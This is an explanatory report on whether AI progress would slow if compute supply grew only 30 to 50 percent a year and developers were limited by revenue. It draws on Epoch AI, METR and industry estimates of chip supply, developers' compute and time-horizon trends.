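# Will AI Progress Continue at a Slower Rate When Revenue Limits the Growth of Computing Power?

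## What the question asks and what limits compute

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train and run their models on large numbers of specialised chips. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations, in chips or in the gigawatts of electricity that the chips draw. In recent years the leading developers have roughly tripled or quadrupled their compute every year, and their models have gone from writing short passages of text to finishing software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. Compute cannot keep growing at that rate indefinitely, because chip factories and power stations take years to build and spending is already very high. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimated that spending on AI chips and data centres was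 close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of gross world product. The question is how fast AI would improve if the physical supply of compute grew by only 30 to 50 percent a year and each developer could add only as much as its revenue paid for.

### What developers use compute for

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a series of stages. In pre-training, a developer feeds a model enormous quantities of text, images or audio, from which it learns general patterns. This occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Running the finished model, to answer customers or to do work, is called inference. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said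 that ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much money.

Developers also need compute for experiments. As Tadepalli (2026) describes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers think up ideas and write the code, but they need research compute to find out which ideas work. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. If such a company ran short of compute, it would have to choose between its research and its customers.

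More compute has been associated with more capable models for several reasons. It lets developers train larger models on more data, which has tended to improve performance across many tasks. It also lets a finished model work longer on a hard problem before answering, and lets developers run more of the experiments that produce better methods. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year and training data about 2.5-fold, while algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute, has added a further two- to sixfold. Because all of these have risen together, the historical record does not directly show how much compute contributed.

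Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 weaken the link further, at least for single training runs. Most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Bengio and colleagues thought that the industry's largest runs had probably passed that mark by the beginning of the year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms but still called compute an important foundation of AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

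In the forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more compute than this figure. A count of the operations that went into one model also leaves out the experiments the developer ran to find its better algorithms.

### Two limits on a developer's compute

A developer is *supply-limited* when it could pay for more compute at current prices but cannot get it. It is *revenue-limited* when it could get more compute but cannot pay for it from revenue and the outside funding that this revenue supports. The lower of the two limits sets what the developer has:

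compute = the smaller of (what suppliers can deliver) and (money available ÷ price)

Suppose a developer has 2 gigawatts of compute, meaning AI chips and supporting equipment that draw 2 gigawatts of electric power. If suppliers could bring it to 5 gigawatts within a year but it can pay for only 4, it ends the year with 4 and is revenue-limited. Another chip factory would then help it only by lowering the price. If suppliers can bring it only to 3 gigawatts, it is supply-limited, and it can use its spare money to get more compute only by outbidding a competitor.

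The rule is a simplification. In a teaching model from Stanford, a single bottleneck also determines how fast compute grows, although according to its notes, several shortages can each partly limit that growth.

The money available can be much larger than a company's sales. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) documents that lenders then provided nearly all of that sum as debt, backed by the company's promises of future lease payments and guarantees from two of its suppliers. The limit therefore depends on expected as well as present revenue, which makes it sensitive to opinion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that developers often have to commit to capacity before they know demand. They risk shrinking their margins if they buy too much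 and losing customers if they buy too little. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut their investment sharply if the expected revenue doesn't arrive.

A single developer can also grow faster than the world's supply of compute for a time by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies with a 20 percent share quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. Once developers can no longer gain share from other users, they can grow as a group no faster than supply, and price determines which of them get the chips. Slow physical growth can therefore limit the industry's total compute while revenue limits how much of it each company can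 buy.

In 2026, the large developers are mostly limited by the supply of computing power. Anthropic was struggling in October to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026). Epoch AI judged in August that financing was unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. The revenue-limited case is therefore a forecast, although The Information has already described capital rather than compute as the emerging bottleneck.

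### What 30 to 50 percent a year means

The figure of 30 to 50 percent is an assumption, and supply is now growing far faster. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some years ago CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the cost of training, the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would soon slow the growth of compute, and thought the slowdown might already have begun. But at the start of 2026 Bengio and colleagues still put growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, which is a reason for caution about the timing of any slowdown.

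The assumption also needs a unit. Forty percent more chips, 40 percent more gigawatts and 40 percent more computing power are different amounts, because chips keep improving. Between the second and third quarters of 2026 the chipmaker Broadcom increased its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, by about 65 percent, yet the computing power of those shipments doubled, as Epoch AI's *AI scaling* records. For gigawatts, suppose that suppliers deliver 40 percent more of them than the year before and that each new gigawatt does 30 percent more computation:

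1.4 × 1.3 = 1.82

Deliveries of computing power then grow by about 80 percent, twice the 40 percent figure. The 30 percent is realistic. Epoch AI measures OpenAI's data centres in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. It gets about 100,000 for 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million for 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so computing power per gigawatt grew by roughly a third each year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection from 2025, similarly multiplies the improvement in chip performance by the growth in the number of chips.

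| Assumption | Yearly growth in computing power | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power itself grows 30–50% a year | 1.3–1.5× | 32–21 months | 4–8× |
| Gigawatts grow 30–50% a year, each new one 30% more productive | 1.7–1.95× | 16–12 months | 14–28× |
| Computing power triples or quadruples each year | 3–4× | 8–6 months | about 240–1,000× |

Anyone who quotes the premise without its unit may be off by a factor of three or four after five years, but both slow cases are still far below the recent trend.

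"Growth of computing power" can also refer to either yearly deliveries or the installed total. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than You's figure for new chips. The two growth rates can also differ in a slowdown. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and added 10 million every year, deliveries would not grow, but the total would rise by 50 percent in the first year, 33 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third. If deliveries instead grow at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate.

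Operations are also an imperfect unit, because users want finished work. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

### Stopping, slowing and keeping pace

People who speak of an AI slowdown may mean that progress stops, so that new models are no better than old ones, or that it continues at a lower rate. Slower growth in compute might also leave the pace of progress unchanged, if better algorithms or AI systems that do AI research make up the difference. Bengio and colleagues present scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that distinguish these outcomes and give a precedent for each. Progress could stop, as it did for the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500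 knots. It could slow, as antibiotic discovery did after the 1960s, when researchers had used up the easy finds. Or it could stay rapid, as it did under Moore's law, with the computing power of chips doubling about every two years for five decades. The OECD also includes a scenario in which progress accelerates.

A limit on revenue alone gives little reason to expect AI progress to stop. Epoch AI points out that even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would grow for years, chips would keep improving, and companies could still research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. The disagreement is over whether progress would slow down.

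Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes the case that progress would slow because developers with less compute than they had planned on would run fewer or smaller experiments and find algorithmic improvements less often. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument, in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of capability. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts the sharpest slowdown of the three. It expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that advances that would have taken about six years at the earlier rate take 20 to 25.

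McCandlish, by contrast, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs grow little. Epoch AI reckons that developers could also keep training runs growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slows, by moving compute from other uses into training. The slowdown might therefore not affect new models at first, and an observer could mistake the delay for evidence that compute matters little.

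### How to tell whether progress has slowed

The most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR developed. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about twelve.

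On this measure, "slower" means a longer doubling time. Bengio and colleagues report that horizons at an 80 percent success rate doubled about every seven months over six years. At that rate, a twelve-hour horizon would grow to 192 hours in 28 months. If the doubling time stretched to 14 months, the horizon would reach 48 hours over the same period, which is still four times its starting length.

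The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact horizons. Opus 4.6's 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR has few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time, which a slowdown would change, moved by less than 10 percent in every variation.

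A harder problem is that equal multiples of a time horizon may not be equally difficult to achieve. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Steady improvement would therefore appear fast over the short range and then slow down, even with no change in compute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement is becoming more difficult.

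Capability indices combine the results of many tests into one score, and a slowdown on them means fewer points gained per year. Some researchers prefer pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index, although their loss was nearly identical. METR estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities. Researchers have not agreed on why.

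## Measurements of how fast computing capacity is growing

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips or of who runs them. Most published figures are estimates by Epoch AI, which works from company accounts, reported prices, satellite images and building permits. Its growth rates are generally more reliable than its totals, because the same percentage error in every year's total does not change the growth rate.

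### How Epoch AI counts chips

Nvidia's chips make up over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. The company does not regularly publish how many it sells, but it reports its revenue from them every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* splits this revenue among Nvidia's chip models, using managers' comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. For Google's TPUs, it starts from Broadcom's revenue and works out a price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, according to its *AI Chip Sales*, because the evidence is indirect and few analysts cover those chips.

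Epoch AI adds up different chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second at its peak. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. These comparisons use the chips' specifications, and performance in use can differ.

Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because the model overestimated Hopper shipments and underestimated Blackwell shipments, and a Blackwell chip does about two and a half times the work of an H100, recent growth may have been slightly faster than the model implied. The error is modest compared with Epoch AI's own 90 percent intervals, most of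 which have an upper end about twice the lower.

By this measure, newly sold computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when customers rushed to buy the H100 after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further, but this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

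Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. Technical faults can add to the delay. Overheating racks reportedly held up many of Nvidia's Blackwell systems for months in early 2025, so usable capacity grew more slowly than sales for a while.

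Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips. This makes little difference while most chips are less than two years old. It would matter more in a slowdown, because old chips would make up more of the stock and replacing them would take more of each year's deliveries.

### The largest data centres

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Their computing power doubled every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore rose by only about 25 percent a year, and most of the growth came from larger budgets. If budgets had stayed flat and hardware had improved at the same rate, computing power would have grown by roughly 25 percent a year, slightly below the slow case of 30 to 50 percent.

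The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the total computing capacity of new chips. The largest site in August 2024 was a Google data centre with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, reached 300,000 in June 2025, and Meta's Prometheus reached 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The largest site can grow faster than the supply of chips because operators are putting a larger share of that supply in one place. That share can still rise a lot, since New Carlisle, the largest site at the end of 2025, held only about 3 percent of the world's operating compute.

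The plans Epoch AI has tracked imply slower growth. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026, and the largest site in those plans, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site would double about every ten months. Builders may miss these dates, or a company may announce a larger site.

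### How much the leading developers use

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The first figure is rounded and could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so capacity may have grown anywhere from 7.6-fold to 12.7-fold over the two years.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts gigawatts into computing power by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. It then divides the added power by the power each type of chip and its server draw to get the number of chips. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

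Epoch AI checked this estimate by dividing OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by typical rental prices. This second method gives almost the same amount for the end of 2025, 1.64 million, but 506,000 instead of 384,000 for the end of 2024. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second. The usual claim that it quadruples every year is reasonable, but the evidence does not rule out growth close to the threefold rate for the world as a whole.

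Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) extends the estimates to four other developers. Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI research division, and SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI.

| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8× |
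| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0× |

Together the five grew a little over fourfold, from about 1.5 million to 6.1 million, while the world's stock roughly tripled. The growth rates for individual companies are less reliable. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2024 compute from its spending, but took the 2025 figure from a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported spending on compute rose only 2.7-fold between the two years.

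The compute used by Google's and Meta's AI laboratories is even harder to estimate, because the companies own far more chips than the laboratories use. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Its finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but part of that half runs Google DeepMind's models for business customers, and part of the other half runs advertising and search. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used 46 percent of the total, with a range of 32 to 67 percent. For Meta, which needs many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see, the range is 33 to 80 percent. Growth in either company's total stock of chips is therefore not a reliable measure of growth in its AI laboratory's compute.

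All these figures measure the compute a developer has available, including rented chips that sit idle at times. Epoch AI does not model how many are idle. The totals also combine compute for research with compute for serving customers. Research had the larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and about half in 2025, so OpenAI's research compute must have grown more slowly than its total.

### How developers gain compute from other users

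Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 18 percent of the 16 million that were probably in operation, which is within Epoch AI's range of 15 to 20 percent. The share would be 24 percent if chips take two quarters to install. The rest served other developers, large and small, as well as companies running models that anyone can download, and systems for recommending content, generating images and studying biology.

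Epoch AI's example of two developers that quadruple their compute while the world total triples follows from a short formula. Each year their share rises by a third:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

| Year | Share of the two developers | Growth in everyone else's compute that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6× |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4× |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1× |
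| 5 | 84% | 1.3× |

For the first four years, other users would still more than double their compute each year, so they might hardly notice the shift. In the sixth year, the two developers would need more chips than exist, so their growth would drop to threefold.

If supply grew more slowly, the developers would reach that point much sooner. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, of which the two developers use 20, and the total grows by 40 percent a year. To quadruple their compute in the first year, they would need 60 more units, but suppliers would deliver only 40. They would have to buy every new chip and take a quarter of the chips that others already use. Doubling every year is more feasible. It would require half of the new chips in the first year, 71 percent in the second and slightly more than the entire new supply in the third. The developers could continue into a fourth year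 by taking existing chips from other users, and would then hold 83 percent of the world total.

A developer with enough revenue could therefore keep doubling its compute for a few years in a market growing by 40 percent, if others were willing to give up theirs. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which SpaceX's own AI developer had been using. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

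Such bidding raises the price of compute for the bidders too. Rental prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. Other users may also refuse to sell their compute. Meta's recommendation systems, for example, support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. Cloud contracts also keep many existing chips off the market because they often run for five years.

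The two developers' rivals have the same ambition. The five developers in the earlier table already used about 38 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If all five quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would need the entire total in less than three and a half years. An 84 percent share for two companies is therefore best read as the most they could gain.

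### Why training runs have grown faster than the chip stock

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval four- to sixfold). The total computing power of all Nvidia chips in existence has grown much more slowly, about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Training runs could outpace the chips because a run's compute also depends on how many of the available chips the developer assigns to it, how efficiently it uses them and how long it runs them.

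Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Together with the 2.3-fold annual growth in chips, this accounts for 3.2-fold annual growth in the computing power used per run. The remaining factor of about 1.55 must have come mostly from developers putting a larger share of the world's chips into each run and using them better. If the stock of chips grew by 40 percent a year and both other trends continued, the computing power per run would still triple each year. If runs also stopped getting longer, it would grow 2.2-fold a year, and if developers also could not put a larger share of chips into each run or use them better, it would grow 1.4-fold.

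Runs will probably stop getting longer, because a developer that starts early commits itself to old methods and old chips. Epoch AI takes algorithms to improve threefold a year and the performance of chips per dollar 1.35-fold. If a developer wants to release a model on a given date and trains it for *T* years, it gives up *T* years of both improvements. The value of the run is then proportional to

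*T* ÷ (3 × 1.35)^*T*

which is highest when *T* = 1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35), or 0.71 years. This is Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months. On the trend since 2020, which rests on 38 models, the longest runs will reach it around May 2027, though the 90 percent interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

The benefit of longer runs shrinks gradually and is nearly gone well before the nine-month limit. By the same formula, runs of six months and of a year each achieve about 94 percent of the best possible result. A developer that lengthens its runs from six months to nine therefore uses 50 percent more compute for almost no gain. Developers can reduce the trade-off by adding new chips during a run.

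The best length for a training run also depends on how fast algorithms improve. It would be about 12 months if they improved only twofold a year, and less than six months if they improved sixfold. If AI systems sped up the search for better algorithms, developers would have reason to shorten their training runs, and the compute in each run could stop growing even if neither supply nor revenue limited it.

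### Capacity for running agents

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, make demands on chips that peak operations do not measure. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, Li measured capacity for agents by combining chip sales with an index of how well different chips run models. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw computing power supported about 77 percent more agent work than a year before.

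Memory is probably part of the explanation. An AI agent has to keep long documents and a record of its earlier steps in memory, and newer chips can hold more of them. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's H100 and H200 as one H100-equivalent each, although the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 141.

If this improvement continued, a 40 percent rise in computing power would increase the capacity to run agents about 2.5-fold. That would considerably help a developer limited by revenue, which could serve more paying customers with its existing chips, or serve the same number and move some chips to research. One year's measurement is not enough to tell whether the improvement will last, and it does not apply to training.

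In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the world's capacity to process them. It expected a shortage soon, especially for agents working with long inputs. The best models would probably become more expensive, and everyday users would probably move to smaller ones. A shortage would also increase what a developer earns from each chip that serves customers, so the developer would give up more revenue by keeping chips for research.

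## Engineering estimates of how fast chip supply can grow

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, so growth of 30 to 50 percent a year would be a sharp slowdown. Whether that is plausible depends on how quickly manufacturers can add machines and factories. Engineering estimates suggest that supply could grow by well over 50 percent a year until about 2030, as manufacturers shift capacity from phone and PC chips to AI chips. Growth could then fall to between 30 and 50 percent, unless equipment makers keep expanding quickly.

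### From silicon wafer to data centre

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory builds circuits layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer, and other machines then deposit or remove material. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that use it. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors. Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also use EUV machines. These companies stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. In the last step, advanced packaging, TSMC joins the processor and the HBM into one unit.

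Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before. Adding capacity takes much longer. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says that a chip factory takes two to three years to build and a data centre less than one. His firm tracks both kinds of construction. He expects factory space to be the main bottleneck in 2026 and 2027, and EUV machines to replace it in 2028 or 2029.

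**Processors.** TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction, according to the transcript of its October 2026 call with analysts reproduced in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). It plans capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, compared with about $100 billion over the previous three years combined. New factories for 3-nanometre processors, such as Nvidia's Rubin chips, should start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. TSMC has also decided to build another one in Taiwan, which should start in the first half of 2028. A factory that TSMC approves today therefore adds almost nothing before 2028, so the supply of processors until then depends mostly on decisions it has already made.

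TSMC also has quicker ways to expand. It is converting equipment from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production and getting more wafers out of existing factories. It expects its yearly capacity for 2-nanometre processors, the next generation, to more than double in 2027. That growth is from a low base, as these processors brought in 8 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

**Memory.** Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built hardly any new factories for several years. When AI demand pushed prices up, they started building again, but Patel expects no substantial new factory space before late 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, Micron has bought a factory in Taiwan from a maker of older chips. HBM makes the shortage worse because an HBM wafer holds a third to a quarter as much data as a wafer of ordinary memory.

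AI chips could in principle use ordinary memory, but they would run far more slowly because much of the processor would sit idle waiting for data. One stack of the HBM in Rubin transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory that occupies the same length of the chip's edge transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, or 20 to 40 times less.

Equipment orders show that memory makers are expanding quickly. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that ASML expects its machine sales to memory makers to rise 75 percent in 2026, compared with 25 percent for makers of advanced processors. Memory makers are adding capacity for both HBM and ordinary memory, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Their newest products also need more EUV layers, so some of the extra equipment is needed just to make the same number of wafers.

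TSMC's capacity for its main packaging method, CoWoS, rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. These figures, which Epoch AI collected from industry analysts, imply growth of about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Packaging was a serious bottleneck in those years, but TSMC could expand packaging capacity much faster than it can build a processor factory.

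**Power.** The three makers of the most efficient gas turbines can together supply about 60 gigawatts a year, and only part of that goes to data centres. Patel still thinks power will not be the main limit, because developers can also use ship engines, converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment and counts hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres.

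These sources cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, and that doubling the price of power would raise this to about $1.50. Skilled labour may be harder to find. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people, so building 100 gigawatts in the same way would take more than 400,000. Patel expects builders to reduce that number by having factories in Asia assemble whole sections of a data centre. TSMC has sent staff to check power supplies and construction at American data centres, and told analysts in October that its customers there were well prepared.

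### How many chips the lithography machines can support

Patel's calculation starts with the wafers that go into one gigawatt of Rubin chips: about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre processors, 6,000 of older 5-nanometre processors and 170,000 of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

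75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines for every gigawatt of chips a year. Those 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, a small part of the roughly $50 billion that a gigawatt of compute costs, so buyers of compute could easily pay much more for them. ASML has difficulty making more machines because its suppliers cannot expand quickly. The optics company Zeiss, for example, makes about 18 extremely precise mirrors for each machine, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work.

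Patel estimates that 250 to 300 EUV machines are already installed. He expects ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. If all of them were used for AI chips, at 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could support 200 gigawatts of new chips a year. The table starts from 275 machines and fills in the years for which Patel gives no figure.

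| Year | Machines added | Installed at the end of the year | Growth in installed machines | Most AI chips they could support (gigawatts a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 345 | 25% | 99 |
| 2027 | 80 | 425 | 23% | 121 |
| 2028 | 87 | 512 | 20% | 146 |
| 2029 | 93 | 605 | 18% | 173 |
| 2030 | 100 | 705 | 17% | 201 |
| 2031 | 100 | 805 | 14% | 230 |

The 200 gigawatts is an upper limit, not a forecast, because phones, PCs, cars and ordinary servers also need advanced chips. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has said he wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the total.

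### Why growth can stay fast until about 2030

In this calculation, the number of EUV machines never grows by more than about 25 percent a year. The supply of AI chips has grown much faster because newer chips do more computation and AI chips have made up a rising share of the factories' output.

That share still has room to rise. Patel estimates that the industry is deploying 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI chips in 2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, making these chips would take 70 to 105 machines, or roughly a quarter to a third of those installed. Reaching 200 gigawatts in 2030 would mean that the gigawatts deployed each year grow by 60 to 80 percent annually. If each new gigawatt also did 30 percent more computation than one deployed the year before, deliveries of computing power would grow 2.1- to 2.3-fold a year, close to the present rate. If AI got only half of the machines by 2030, deliveries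 would still grow about 1.8- to 1.9-fold a year.

Epoch AI's figures for 2025 also show plenty of room in processor production. The four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor output, but over 90 percent of its HBM and CoWoS packaging. Suppose that the output of advanced wafers grows 20 percent a year and that each wafer yields 30 percent more computing power than the year before. For computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold, AI's share of the wafers would have to rise 1.6-fold a year:

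12% → 19% → 31% → 49% → 79% → 126%

AI would then need more than the entire supply in 2030. This estimate doesn't depend on Patel's count of machines, but it points to about the same date.

Patel himself is less optimistic, saying in the same interview that AI can take no more capacity from phones and PCs. That is hard to reconcile with the 12 percent figure. It also conflicts with his account of memory, where consumer devices still take more than half of the supply and rising prices are forcing phone makers to buy less. TSMC still earned 21 percent of its revenue from smartphones in the third quarter of 2026. His claim makes more sense in the short term, because chipmakers have already promised most of their output to customers. Factories also cannot switch quickly between processors and memory, so a fall in phone sales does not automatically free the type of capacity that AI chips need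 most.

### Where a rate of 30 to 50 percent could come from

Once AI can gain no more share, its chip supply can grow only as fast as total production and the chips themselves improve. If ASML adds 100 machines to 700, production capacity rises by 14 percent. If each gigawatt of new chips also does 20 to 35 percent more computation than the year before, the result is:

1.14 × 1.20 ≈ 1.37

1.14 × 1.35 ≈ 1.54

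Deliveries of computing power would then grow by about 37 to 54 percent a year. This calculation is an illustration, but it shows that 30 to 50 percent is a plausible growth rate for computing power in the early 2030s. Gigawatts would grow by only 14 percent a year under the same assumptions.

The range of 20 to 35 percent is in line with the recent past, when the computing power per gigawatt of OpenAI's data centres rose by about a third a year. Future improvement may be uneven. Estimates by the forum user Vladimir Nesov imply that a gigawatt of Rubin chips does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as a gigawatt of Blackwell chips. A gigawatt of Feynman chips, due in 2028, would do only about 1.25 times as many as a gigawatt of Rubin chips.

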